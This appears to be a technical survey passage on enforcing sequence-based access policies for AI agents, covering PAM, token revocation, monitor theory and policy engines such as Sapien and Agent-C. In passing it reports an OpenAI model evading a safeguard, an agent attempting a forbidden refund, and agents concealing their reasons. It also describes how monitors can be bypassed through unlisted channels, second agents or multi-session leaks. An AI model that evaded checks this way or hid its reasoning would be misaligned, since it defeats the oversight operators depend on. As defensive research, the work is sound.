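The approver in a PAM system grants access for a stated reason, and the system assumes that the reason holds until the access expires. Mukhija and Gupta describe an agent that has approval to buy cloud computing capacity at nine in the morning. By half past eleven, the company has cancelled the project, or text the agent has read has changed its goal, but the approval is still valid. A human buyer would probably hear about the cancellation and stop, but the agent continues unless someone tells it or withdraws its access.

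Shorter approvals reduce this risk, but some tasks take days or weeks. South gives the example of an agent that prepares for a new employee's arrival by ordering equipment, creating accounts and arranging benefits. A token tied to one person's login would expire long before the agent finished. South therefore recommends giving the agent its own durable identity, but acknowledges that this identity would be valuable to steal. For exceptional steps, an existing standard lets the agent send an approval request to someone's phone and continue with other work while it waits.

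Mukhija and Gupta propose checking each privileged action against a purpose that the operator has registered for the agent. If an agent registered to resolve billing disputes starts exporting customer records for what looks like market research, the system should refuse. This would catch large departures from the registered purpose, but it would do less to limit the complaints agent, whose purpose covers both reading customer records and writing to couriers. Mukhija and Gupta report no tests of how well software can judge purpose, and a purpose broad enough to allow useful work may also allow many unwanted actions.

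### A session with a start and an end

Privileged access management limits and records access by session, and withdraws it when the session closes. HashiCorp's *Agentic AI changes the shape of trust* objects that "Agents don't work in sessions. They work in actions", but this is an overstatement for some agents. In Okta's demonstration, the software created an account on the server for one session and removed it at the end, as it might for a person.

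Access that outlasts an agent's task causes problems. HashiCorp describes an agent that gathers data for a report and finishes without incident, but its role stays active and its credential stays in a cache. In this example, nobody can establish three months later which agent used that access or what else it touched. HashiCorp says this already happens in many companies, but it cites no specific case and gives no figures.

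Cancelling the original credential may not stop everything that began with it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) identifies several things that can survive:

- another token that the agent obtained by using the original one;
- a job that logged in with the token and is still running;
- an operation that a system has already accepted and will complete without checking the token again.

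For example, the complaints agent might schedule an email for eight in the morning, and the operator might cancel the agent's access at midnight. If the mail system checks permission only when it accepts the message, the email still goes out. The paper proposes treating a shutdown as unfinished until there is evidence that everything the agent started has closed, and listing anything without that evidence as open or unknown.

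Current standards do not guarantee that cancelling a token also cancels one exchanged for it. Jones and colleagues explain that the exchange creates no tight link between the two tokens, so whether cancelling one affects the other depends on the product. South calls the problem "largely unsolved" when agents have passed restricted tokens down a chain without contacting the issuer. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* describes one remedy, in which every token refers to its parent and the service checks the whole chain before acting. An operator could then cancel a single branch, but each extra level of delegation would slow the check.

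It is also harder to decide when an agent's access should end. An employee loses access when she leaves or changes jobs. For agents, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists triggers including a completed task, a cancelled workflow, a new prompt or model, corrupted memory and an abnormal pattern of calls. It recommends a suspended state, separate from retirement, so that an operator can stop an agent without deleting the records needed to explain what it did.

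### A recording that someone can review

Session recordings deter misuse and help investigators reconstruct it only if someone can follow them. An agent can make more calls than a human reviewer can follow, and when it impersonates a user, the log may not separate its actions from the user's. The problem is worst for agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing. South notes that these agents bypass the usual controls on programs and are hard for a website to distinguish from the person whose account they use.

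Delegation can fix much of this. Okta's log of its demonstration contains seven linked events between the analyst's login and the agent's connection to the server, each traceable to the analyst. An agent's tool calls are also structured data, which software can search far more easily than a video of an administrator's screen, so in that respect the agent is easier to review.

The reviewer still has to know what to look for. A common approach is to look for anything unusual, which works for service accounts because they do the same things every day. But Mukhija and Gupta note that agents routinely do new things, so an alarm triggered by new behavior would go off constantly. A reviewer could instead search for a known bad combination, such as reading a record and then sending an external email, if the log ties both actions to the same task.

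### Damage that someone can undo

Reviewing access afterwards makes sense if the organisation can correct the problems it finds. Review also deters people, because an administrator knows she could lose her job over what a recording shows. An agent can't be deterred this way, although the person or organisation that runs it still has something to lose.

Every identity control described so far affects only future calls. Cancelling a token does not restore a deleted database or take back a customer's details already sent to a courier. Periodic reviews can also be too slow to keep a repair from being undone. HashiCorp warns that an agent with permission to change infrastructure may reintroduce a previously fixed security flaw between reviews.

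South gives the most extreme example, an agent that runs a city's water supply. The operator would need to set limits in advance, such as a maximum pressure, and send any action outside them to a person before the agent takes it. Reviewing a recording after a main burst would mainly help prevent the next one.

### Can privileged access management be extended?

Organisations have used service accounts for decades to run backups, payroll and software updates with nobody at the keyboard. These accounts can work without a person because they usually run fixed code, which determines what they do with their access. Privileged access management (PAM) otherwise leaves those decisions to a trusted administrator, but an agent has no fixed code to constrain its actions and is not a person who can be held accountable for them.

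Makers of identity software raise a stronger objection. Okta argues for keeping privileged access management (PAM) because it can provide just-in-time access, granted for one session and then withdrawn. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes applying or extending existing standards instead of inventing new ones. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft.

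All of these sources have a commercial interest in the subject. Okta sells both the login system and the PAM product, and argues that customers are safer buying the two from one supplier. HashiCorp, which maintains that PAM was built around people, sells software for managing credentials. TechRadar's *When identity isn't human*, which calls older controls too static for agents, is by the security chief of Ping Identity, another identity company. Kasselman and his co-authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Anyone can check the technical claims against the specifications, but these interests are a reason to discount the claims about how widespread the problem is, for which Okta, HashiCorp and Ping Identity's security chief offer no figures.

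One way to judge the dispute is to assume that Okta gets everything it asks for, so every agent has its own identity, holds only the permissions its task requires, and loses them when the task ends. The cases below combine earlier examples with some invented ones.

| Failure | Would narrower, shorter access prevent it? | What else would someone have to check? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent investigating a server deletes its data | Yes. Okta gave its agent read-only access | Nothing |
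| An agent uses an old token it finds in a file | Yes, if no long-lived tokens exist | Nothing |
| The complaints agent reads a customer's record and emails it outside | No, the task needs both permissions | What the agent read before it wrote the email |
| An agent issues 200 refunds, each within its limit, and exceeds the monthly budget | No | The running total |
| An agent buys servers for a project cancelled an hour ago | Only if its access happened to expire first | Whether the reason for the approval still holds |
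| An agent whose job is to delete old disks deletes the wrong one | No | Which disk it chose, and whether anyone can restore it |

Narrower access fully addresses the first two cases, and PocketOS's loss is the same kind of case. Operators should therefore start by narrowing access, as the vendors recommend. In the other four cases, the agent uses permissions it needs. Of these, only the email and refund cases need a rule about earlier actions. The cancelled project case needs up-to-date information from outside the sequence, and the wrong disk case needs a check on the target or a delay before deletion becomes permanent.

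A PAM system could give the complaints agent permission to read records or permission to send outside email, but never both at once, and this alone would not prevent the leak. After the system takes away the reading permission, any record the agent has read is still in the text the model is working from. To prevent the leak, the system would have to refuse the sending permission because the agent had read a record earlier.

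At that point the PAM system is applying a sequence policy. A vendor could in principle build this, but the product would have to authorize each sensitive action beforehand instead of authorizing once per session, and keep a record of what the agent and its sub-agents had done. Okta's demonstration included a check on individual commands, but Okta describes no such record. An operator choosing between products could ask to see both features working, whether or not the vendor calls the product PAM.

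## Formal results: what a monitor of action sequences can and cannot prevent

An operator that records its agents' actions still has to decide which rules to enforce with that record. Proofs can settle part of that question because they apply to every agent and enforcement point that meets their assumptions. But they don't show how often events occur, and they help an operator only as far as their assumptions match its systems.

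### Rules about history that predate agents

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson published a security model based on commercial data processing, where accurate books matter as much as secrecy. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes one of the model's central rules, which is that the system grants access by a triple of user, program and object. A clerk may therefore change the ledger only through the invoicing program. Under the same rule, the complaints agent could issue refunds through a function that checks the amount but could not edit the payments table directly.

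A triple is still a fixed list that doesn't refer to earlier actions. Separation of duty, the principle that nobody should complete a sensitive transaction alone, can depend on them. The simplest version gives two clerks different roles. In a dynamic version, any clerk may enter or approve payments, but nobody may approve a payment she entered herself, so the system has to look up who entered it. Nash and Poland gave an example of a dynamic policy from real commerce and argued that mechanisms built to the US government's security criteria of the time could not enforce it by themselves. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which enforced a sensible policy with separation of duty but did not satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules.

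Under the Chinese Wall policy, the files a market analyst may open depend on those he has already opened. The policy is meant to stop analysts from advising a company while holding inside knowledge of its competitor. Brewer and Nash group files by company, and companies into classes of competitors. Suppose the system holds files on a bank and two competing oil companies. A new analyst may open any of them. Once he has opened a file on one oil company, he may still open the bank's files, but the system blocks him from opening the other oil company's.

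To apply the rule, the system keeps a table of who has opened what. When a user asks for file *r*, it checks every file *c* that he has already opened and grants the request only if, for each one,

class(*c*) ≠ class(*r*) or company(*c*) = company(*r*).

A fixed list of permissions fails here much as it did with the complaints agent's email. The analyst can read both oil companies' files if both are listed, but he can't choose between them if only one is. Brewer and Nash also describe a manager who wants a second analyst to take over a client when the first falls ill. Whether that is safe depends on what the second analyst has already read, which his permissions do not show.

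Brewer and Nash keep the history for each person, not for each program they run. Otherwise an analyst could open Oil Company A in one program and Oil Company B in another. If an enforcement point starts a new history for every agent, an employee can get around it the same way by starting a second agent.

Information can also cross the wall through a third company's file. One analyst copies something from Oil Company A's file into the bank's file, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B reads it. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid a user to write to one company's files while he can read another company's data, unless that data is disguised so that nobody can identify the company. The rule also blocks harmless edits. An analyst who has opened files on both the bank and Oil Company A can no longer correct a spelling mistake in either.

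### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the general limits of this kind of control. He considers a monitor that follows one run of a program step by step and stops the program if its next step would break the policy. For an agent, the record of a run is its action sequence. The monitor has no information about later steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances.

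Any policy that such a monitor can enforce exactly has to meet three conditions:

1. Each run complies or fails by itself, without reference to other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, no later action can put it right.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

The second condition holds because a program may stop at any moment, so a violation that the monitor lets pass may never be repaired. Computer scientists call a policy that meets all three conditions a safety property, meaning that a specified bad thing never happens. The bad thing need not be dangerous, so a rule against sending two newsletters in one week is also a safety property.

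The rule that the complaints agent must not email outside the company after reading a customer's record meets all three. Schneider's first example is almost the same, a rule against sending messages after reading a file. He draws it as an automaton, a set of states with arrows for the actions that lead from one state to another. The complaints agent's version needs two states:

| Current state | Proposed action | Verdict | Next state |
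|---|---|---|---|
| No record read (the start) | Read a customer's record | Allow | Record read |
| No record read | Anything else, including outside email | Allow | No record read |
| Record read | Email an outside address | Refuse | None, because no arrow exists for this action |
| Record read | Anything else | Allow | Record read |

The shortest violation is two actions long, a read followed by an outside email. Every longer violation begins with a finite sequence of actions, or prefix, that already breaks the rule, and no later action can undo the violation. In Schneider's basic model, the monitor stops the whole program at that point. An enforcement point could instead refuse only the email and notify the agent, but Schneider finds that adding this option does not change which policies are enforceable.

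Some rules require a monitor with more than two states. For a monthly refund budget *B*, the state is the total paid so far, *s*. The monitor allows a refund of *r* only if *s* + *r* ≤ *B*, and the new state is *s* + *r*. With a budget of $5,000 and refunds of $40 each, it allows 125 refunds and refuses the 126th, even though each is within the per-refund limit. A monitor can count an agent's failed attempts in the same way. The Chinese Wall's rule on opening files also needs more than two states, and Basin (2012) classifies history-based access control in general as enforceable.

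Other reasonable rules are not safety properties. "Every customer who complains must eventually get an answer" is not one, because an unanswered complaint may still get its answer later. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. If an agent must release rented servers within an hour, stopping the agent doesn't help, because the monitor cannot stop time and the stopped agent cannot release the servers. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. An operator would do better to rent servers that shut down by themselves.

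His result also assumes that the monitor receives every relevant action and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the definition of sending has to include them all. The complaints agent might invite the courier to a calendar event and put the customer's details in the description. If the automaton's definition of outside email omits invitations, it will allow this one while correctly enforcing its rule. Kaptein and colleagues raise a related problem with agents that write code. When an agent runs a script, the enforcement point may record a single action even if the script reads fifty records and sends fifty messages.

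### Withholding and adding actions

Some useful rules let a run break them briefly and then recover. For example, if every refund must have a matching entry in the accounts, the run breaks the rule when it issues a refund and complies again once it records the entry. A monitor that can only allow an action or stop the run cannot enforce this rule without blocking every legitimate refund, because once it allows a refund, it has no remedy if the entry never comes.

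Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), proved that a monitor can enforce many such rules if it can also suppress actions and insert them. They model this monitor as an edit automaton. With refunds it would work as follows:

1. The agent requests a refund. The monitor withholds the request but tells the agent that it has gone through.
2. The agent writes the entry in the accounts, which completes a valid pair.
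3. The monitor releases the refund and then the entry.

If the agent never writes the entry, the money is not sent. Databases similarly group changes and make them permanent together. If the agent has just forgotten the entry, the monitor could insert it, provided the monitor has the credentials to write to the accounts.

Ligatti and colleagues require that the actions reaching the outside world obey the policy, and that the monitor leave unchanged any run that already obeys it. They prove that an edit automaton can meet both requirements for what they call renewal properties, as long as doing nothing is acceptable and a computer can decide whether a finite run complies. A renewal property accepts an endless run exactly when the run keeps returning to a point where everything so far is valid. All safety properties qualify, and so do rules about completed transactions.

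The class excludes some policies, such as a requirement that an agent eventually close every connection it opens. Suppose the agent always opens a new connection before closing the previous one. Each connection is eventually closed, but at least one is always open, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can release the actions it has withheld.

A more practical limit for agents is that a monitor can pretend to carry out an action only if the agent does not need the real result. Ligatti and colleagues use the example of email, where a monitor cannot wait for the reply to a message before deciding whether to send it. The complaints agent's question to the courier has this problem because the agent needs the answer. Its closing report to the sales team needs no reply, so a monitor could hold the report for as long as a check takes. Pretending is also risky when the agent uses a language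 model, because if the monitor reports a refund that has not been made, the agent may tell the customer that it has gone through.

### From yes or no to a probability

Schneider's automaton allows an action or refuses it. Kaptein and colleagues let a policy return a probability, and include the rest of the organisation in the calculation. They write policy *j* as a function:

π<sub>j</sub>(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

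*A* is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and owner. *P* is the path so far, and *s*\* is the proposed action with its arguments. Σ is the state of the organisation, a shared record of facts such as which agents have read which kinds of data. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must give the same result, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

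In their policy on outside messages, the score is the highest sensitivity of any data read so far, divided by the scale's maximum. If the scale runs to 5 and the most sensitive record the complaints agent has read is rated 4, an email to the courier scores 0.8 and an email to a colleague scores 0. The operator sets the scores at which the enforcement point refuses an action or pauses for a person.

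If this function ignores *P*, Σ and the action's arguments, it reduces to the access-control function given earlier. Prompting, which means giving the model written instructions such as "Never email customer data", does not fit the function because it neither scores nor blocks a proposed action. If the instruction cuts forbidden proposals from 50 in every 1,000 tasks to 5, those five still go through. Kaptein and colleagues call prompting a special case in their abstract and "not a case at all" in their argument, and the second description follows from their definition.

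An operator with several policies needs a combined score. Kaptein and colleagues use

*v* = 1 − (1 − π<sub>1</sub>)(1 − π<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − π<sub>n</sub>),

the probability that the action violates at least one policy. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.64, so the enforcement point might refuse an action that every policy rates as low risk. Kaptein and colleagues warn of this effect. The formula is also exact only if the policies' violations are independent, and for two policies about outside email they probably are not.

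A bigger difficulty is that nobody yet has the data to calibrate the scores, so that about 70 in 100 actions scored 0.7 turn out to be violations. Checking this would require people to label a large number of recorded runs. For this reason the authors' company, Kyvvu, treats the scores in its product as ratings of severity. The paper reports no experiment, although other groups have tested working policy engines. Its authors expect most practical policies to be simple thresholds, such as whether an approval has occurred or a count has reached its limit. Those need no calibrated probability, and Schneider's result already covers them.

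### When every run is acceptable but the pattern is not

Every monitor described so far checks one run at a time. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, prove that such monitors cannot enforce a certain kind of rule without raising false alarms.

Their example is an assistant finding a time for a team meeting. Its user lets it share when she is free or busy, but not why. The assistant reads her calendar, works out the open slots and sends a proposal. Two versions of her week might have the same free slots but differ in what fills one busy slot. The assistant offers slot 10 if that busy slot contains an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 if it contains a confidential interview.

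Either proposal is fine by itself, but the choice between them depends on the secret. A colleague who learned the pattern could guess from an offer of slot 11 that an interview was taking place. The dependence on the secret might come from a planted instruction or from a harmless quirk in how the model breaks ties, and a per-action check cannot distinguish the two causes.

Pandey and colleagues call this a compositional authorization failure, a term for any case where every action passes its own check but the actions together break the operator's overall policy. The actions may occur in a single run, as when the complaints agent reads a record and then emails it outside, or across two runs, as in the calendar example.

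An ordinary safety property needs one finite run to prove a violation. A rule is 2-safety if two finite runs are always enough. Pandey and colleagues state the calendar rule, which they call the purpose condition, for any set *S* of runs:

for all *t* and *t*′ in *S*, if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′)).

- low(*t*) is the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs.
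- hi(*t*) is the sensitive material that the agent may read, here the full calendar.
- *D* picks out the part of that material which may influence what the agent discloses, here the pattern of free and busy slots.
- obs(*t*) is what the agent discloses.
- α keeps the parts that matter to the policy, such as the slots on offer, any reason given and the recipient.

The condition requires the agent to disclose the same things in any two runs that have the same task and the same permitted information. The two calendar runs have the same task and free slots, but the agent offers slot 10 in one and slot 11 in the other, so together they break the condition.

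The proof that a single-run monitor cannot help takes a few lines:

1. Take any run *t* and consider the set that contains only *t*. The only comparison available is between *t* and itself.
2. Since α(obs(*t*)) always equals α(obs(*t*)), that set satisfies the condition. So every run, taken alone, complies.
3. A monitor that judges single runs and never raises a false alarm must not flag a run that complies. It therefore flags no run at all.
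4. A monitor that flags nothing detects no violation.

The argument holds however sophisticated the monitor is and however much of the run it records. Sharing memory across agents, as Kaptein and colleagues propose, is not enough, because the shared memory combines records of what several agents did, while the calendar rule concerns what one agent would have done had the interview been an ordinary meeting. To help, the shared memory would have to include comparable earlier runs, with their hidden context, and the monitor would have to compare them.

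However, the definition of "false alarm" includes some warnings that operators would want. Suppose the assistant had written in its working notes, "Offer slot 11, because the other slot is a confidential interview." A monitor that flagged this run would raise a false alarm, because the run still complies when taken alone, but most operators would be glad of the warning. The result is therefore less restrictive in practice when an agent writes down its reasons, as OpenAI's long-running model did while evading a safeguard. But operators cannot rely on such notes, since the agent may omit the real reason or give a wrong one.

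Random variation makes detection harder still. A language model may offer different slots on two attempts at the same task, so a difference between two runs may not indicate a leak. An assistant leaks the hidden reason if that reason changes the probability of any offer. Suppose one assistant offers slot 10 half the time whatever the calendar contains, and another offers it 80% of the time when the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and 20% of the time when it is an interview. Only the second leaks the reason. Either assistant could offer slot 11, so one run cannot distinguish them. Many runs can provide strong statistical evidence, but never certainty.

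### What an operator can do about the calendar

A monitor can catch every leak of this kind if the operator accepts false alarms. For example, it could block every proposal once the assistant has read why the user is busy. This rule is as blunt as the ban on outside email after reading a record, and here it would stop the assistant from doing its job.

The operator could also compare runs, either before deployment or during later audits. A tester copies the calendar, changes the reasons while keeping the same slots free, and runs the assistant on both versions several times. This requires extra runs, and somebody has to decide which information is permitted and which differences are relevant. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions may take considerable human judgement in a realistic workflow.

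Preventing the leak is often simpler. If the step that writes the proposal receives only the free and busy slots, the reasons cannot influence it. Pandey and colleagues describe this as generating the disclosure from the authorised view alone. This approach needs no monitor and is in effect a narrow permission applied inside the task. However, the assistant can no longer use the reasons for helpful purposes, such as identifying which meetings the user would happily move.

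### Tests with models as judges and as agents

Pandey and colleagues built a program that searches for the shortest violations and used it to produce the calendar pair. They then asked nine language models to judge it. Ten scenarios varied the slots, the hidden reason and the wording, and each model judged every scenario three times, for 30 trials:

| What the model received | Result |
|---|---|
| The violating runs, one action at a time | Eight models blocked nothing; Kimi-K2.6 blocked an action in 3 of 30 trials |
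| Harmless runs, one action at a time | Seven models blocked nothing; DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked an action in 2 trials and Kimi-K2.6 in 1 |
| An openly forbidden action, forwarding material outside | All nine blocked it in all 30 trials |
| Both violating runs together | Eight models flagged all 30; Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17 |

The third row shows that the models were not simply approving everything. They failed on the first task because one action does not contain the information they needed, and most succeeded once they had it. Kimi's three blocks are too close to its one block on harmless runs to count as detection. The last row shows that comparing two runs can find this leak, but the published counts do not include how often the models flagged harmless pairs, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

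The researchers also looked for the leak in a working agent by running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 80 scheduling episodes that differed only in the hidden reason. The agent never leaked, which puts the likely rate for that task below 3.7% at 95% confidence. Their first analysis had reported a leak, but the raw output showed that the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word and had picked up an incidental difference in phrasing, so comparing runs can also produce false alarms. The impossibility is proven, but these tests did not catch an agent spontaneously leaking in this way.

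Pandey and colleagues tested a live agent running Qwen3-30B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, on a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Each disclosure was permissible on its own, but together they could exceed the limit. With no guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 rollouts, or attempts at the task. With a guard that checked each action against the declared purpose, it did so in 20, a difference well within chance. With a guard that kept a running total and refused anything over the limit, it never did. The running-total guard also blocked none of the 120 control rollouts in which the agent had no reason to exceed the limit. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

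This failure differs in kind from the calendar leak. A limit on a running total is a safety property, like the refund budget, so one run is enough to show that an agent has exceeded it. The 22 failures are therefore evidence for sequence policies but not for the impossibility proof. The guard's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the guard enforced the same limit that defined a failure. Pandey and colleagues themselves read the score as a sign that the guard works as designed. The 20 failures that remained under the purpose check are more informative, because that check examined every action and still allowed about as many failures as occurred with no guard.

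Most sequence rules resemble the running total more than the calendar leak. Pandey and colleagues sort the failures they study into eight kinds and check the published designs of six existing safeguards against them, without running the software. The two strongest designs, Fides and SAFEFLOW, track where data came from and where it may go. As designed, they cover seven of the eight kinds, six exactly and one with some false alarms. None of the six designs compares runs, so all of them miss the calendar leak. An operator whose agents have no cumulative limits would probably gain more by adding those before trying to prevent such leaks.

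## Experiments with policy engines that judge each action by its history

The running-total guard that Pandey and colleagues tested enforced one rule on one task, whereas a policy engine is an enforcement point that can apply many such rules to whatever an agent does. Since 2025, several research groups have built engines that take earlier actions into account and measured how much harm the engines stop, how many tasks the agent fails to finish with the engine in place, and how long the checking takes.

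Most of these engines work similarly. Suppose the complaints agent has read a customer's record and now tries to email the courier.

1. The engine intercepts the call before it reaches the mail system.
2. It adds the call provisionally to the recorded action sequence.
3. It evaluates the operator's rules on the longer sequence.
4. It allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. After a refusal it takes the call off the record and tells the agent which rule stood in the way, so the agent can try something else.
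5. If the call goes ahead, the engine records the result, because later rules may depend on it.

Two designs from 2025 are often used for comparison. AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, uses triggered rules. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe AgentSpec's rules as having three parts: an event, a test of the current situation and a response. An operator might write, "When the agent proposes a refund, if the amount exceeds $40, ask a person." CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, tracks where data came from. It fixes the steps of a task from the user's request, so text in an incoming email can supply a value for one of those steps but can't add a step. The newer engines try to let the agent choose its own steps while still limiting which sequences of steps are allowed.

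### Sapien: a pattern written for each task

Whether an action is proper often depends on what the user asked for. An agent should send money if she asked it to refund someone, but not if she asked it to summarise her inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system built mainly at Google, therefore uses a language model to write a new policy for every request. That model receives only the request and the tools' documentation, so instructions planted in an email can't influence the policy.

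The policy is a pattern of permitted tool calls. Sapien allows a call only if the sequence so far, with that call added, is a valid prefix, meaning that it could be the start of a complete sequence that fits the pattern. Four operators set the order:

- `read_inbox . send_email` requires the agent to read the inbox before it sends an email.
- `read_inbox + read_calendar` permits one or the other.
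- `search_web*` permits any number of searches.
- `(read_inbox . send_email) || (search_web . post_msg)` permits both subtasks with their steps interleaved, as long as each subtask keeps its own order.

An agent can read an invoice and then pay someone else without breaking a rule about the order of actions. A policy can therefore store the result of a call in a named bound variable and test later calls against it. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy stores the list of invoices when the agent reads it, and permits a payment only to Acme and only for the amount on the list.

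Sometimes a call fits the pattern in two ways. If the agent has to forward an invoice and also answer a question from Bob, a search of the inbox could belong to either subtask. Sapien tracks both possibilities and drops one when a later call fits only the other, so the agent does not have to say which subtask it is working on.

Some requests, such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list", don't reveal what the agent will have to do. For these, the policy contains a deferred hole. At first the policy permits only fetching the list. Once the agent has the list, the policy-writing model fills the hole with a further pattern based on it. This is much stricter than permitting everything after the fetch, but anyone who can edit the list can now add permissions. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user delegated the instructions to the list. That is true, but the user may not have known who else could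 edit it.

Code cannot check every condition. If the user wants a summary of her notes emailed to Alice, the policy can fix the file and the recipient, but deciding whether the email really is a summary takes judgment. Sapien gives a language model the two texts and asks it only that question. A planted instruction might fool the model, but the model cannot approve an email that the rest of the policy forbids, so the email would still have to go to Alice.

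### Agent-C: a logic solver that checks calls as the model writes them

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a tool call earlier, while the language model is still writing it. The model writes the tool's name first and then each argument. If the call breaks a rule, the model goes back and writes a different one.

In the rules, "Before" means that a call requires an earlier one, "After" means that it requires a later one, and "Seq" means that two calls must occur in a given order. "Forall" applies a condition to every call of a kind, and "Exists" applies it to at least one. Agent-C translates the rules and the recorded sequence into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that checks whether the formulas can all be true together. If no continuation of the sequence could satisfy the rules, the model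 has to try again.

Agent-C needs access to the model's internal probabilities to go back a few words and rewrite part of a call, but commercial providers don't fully disclose them. With those providers' models, Agent-C has to request the whole call again. Kamath and colleagues tested both methods on retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It completed 42% of the tasks with partial rewriting and 37% with repeated requests, and broke no rules with either method.

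A rule can also use data from the system the agent is working on. In one test, a simulated customer insists on a PayPal refund for a purchase made by credit card, although shop policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had that policy in its instructions and still tried to send the money to PayPal. Agent-C looked up the original payment method and refused. This was a per-action check with access to the right database, and it did not depend on the agent's earlier actions. The published totals combine such checks with rules about the order of actions, so they are evidence for enforcement outside the model more than for sequence policies in particular.

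### ContrAgent: contracts that require a follow-up

Some rules require the agent to do something later, such as confirming each refund to the customer. Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent expresses its rules as contracts, each with an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. The assumption might be that the approval service returns valid answers, and the guarantee might be that the agent issues refunds only within the approved limit. If something goes wrong, the record shows whether the assumption or the guarantee failed.

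ContrAgent turns each contract into an automaton of the kind Schneider described and updates it after every action without rereading the sequence. When an action creates an obligation, ContrAgent tells the agent what it must do. If the contract requires the follow-up to be the next action, ContrAgent blocks all other actions until the agent has done it. If the contract sets no deadline, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the follow-up never comes. By then the refund has already gone out, and ContrAgent cannot make the agent send the confirmation.

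### One refund rule in three styles

Suppose the mail-order company's rule for order 4417 is that the agent may refund up to $40, but only after a supervisor approves, and must then send the customer a confirmation. The versions below slightly simplify each system's notation.

In Sapien's style, the rule is a pattern. The supervisor's answer goes into the variable `ok`, and `allowed` tests the amount:

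```
get_approval(order="4417")@ok
  . refund(order="4417", amount=PREDICATE(allowed))
  . confirm(order="4417")

allowed(amount):  ok.result == "yes" and amount <= 40
```

In Agent-C's style, it is a pair of conditions on any refund:

```
Before(refund(order=o, amount=a), True,
       f: get_approval(order=p),
       p == o && output(f) == "yes" && a <= 40)
&& After(refund(order=o), True, confirm(order=p), p == o)
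```

ContrAgent's style uses temporal logic, in which U means "until", G "always" and X "at the next action":

```
(not Call(refund) U OutHas(get_approval, "yes")) or G not Call(refund)
G (Call(refund) -> Num(refund, amount) <= 40)
G (Call(refund) -> X Call(confirm))
```

The verdicts below follow from the definitions of each system. The supervisor approves whenever the agent asks.

| Action sequence | Sapien | Agent-C | ContrAgent |
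|---|---|---|---|
| Get approval, refund $40, confirm | Allows all three | Allows all three | Allows all three |
| Refund $40, get approval, confirm | Refuses the refund | Refuses the refund | Refuses the refund |
| Get approval, refund $40, stop | Allows, and raises no alarm | Ends the run with an error | Asks for the confirmation, then records a failure |
| Get approval, refund $40, confirm, refund $40 again | Refuses the second refund | Allows it | Allows it |

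The forbidden sequence in the second row contains the same three calls as the permitted one above it, and all three engines distinguish the two sequences.

In the last row, Sapien's pattern blocks the second refund because the pattern contains only one. The other two rules require certain steps before a refund but don't limit how many refunds one approval covers. Someone writing a rule could easily overlook this, though one more line would fix either rule. Sapien's pattern, however, is too strict, because it would also block a harmless call to look up the order, which isn't in the pattern.

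### Authority that narrows as agents delegate

These rules assume that the engine can connect one agent's actions to another's. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, deals with agents that pass work to other agents. In his design each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources *R* it may touch, the types of action *A* it may take, the classes of data *D* it may handle, and the combinations of actions *X* that it may not make. When one agent delegates to another, the enforcement system combines the first agent's scope with that of the second agent's role:

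*S*<sub>1</sub> ⊓ *S*<sub>2</sub> = (*R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>, *A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>, *D*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>2</sub>, *X*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *X*<sub>2</sub>)

The second agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes and inherits every prohibition from either. Suppose the complaints agent may read records and send email, and it passes the job of writing an email to a mail agent whose role allows sending and deleting email. The mail agent may then send email but not delete it. If the company has prohibited reading a record and emailing someone outside the company in the same session, that ban covers the mail agent too.

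The system keeps one history for the whole session, so it blocks the outside email even though a different agent read the record. Limits on quantities, such as the number of irreversible actions, also pass down the chain of agents, and they raise separate questions when several agents share one limit.

A prohibited pair has no order, so the complaints agent also could not read a record after sending a harmless outside email. The system also lifts the ban on a pair if the operator's declared purpose for the session explicitly includes both actions, as the complaints agent's purpose does. The company could instead write the ban as an ordered sequence, which a declared purpose cannot override.

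The system also keeps history only within a session, so it misses one of Muruaga's own attacks, in which an agent reads data in one session and sends it in another. He lists this as a known limitation. Catching the attack would require a memory that spans sessions, like the one Kaptein and colleagues propose.

### One effect, several routes

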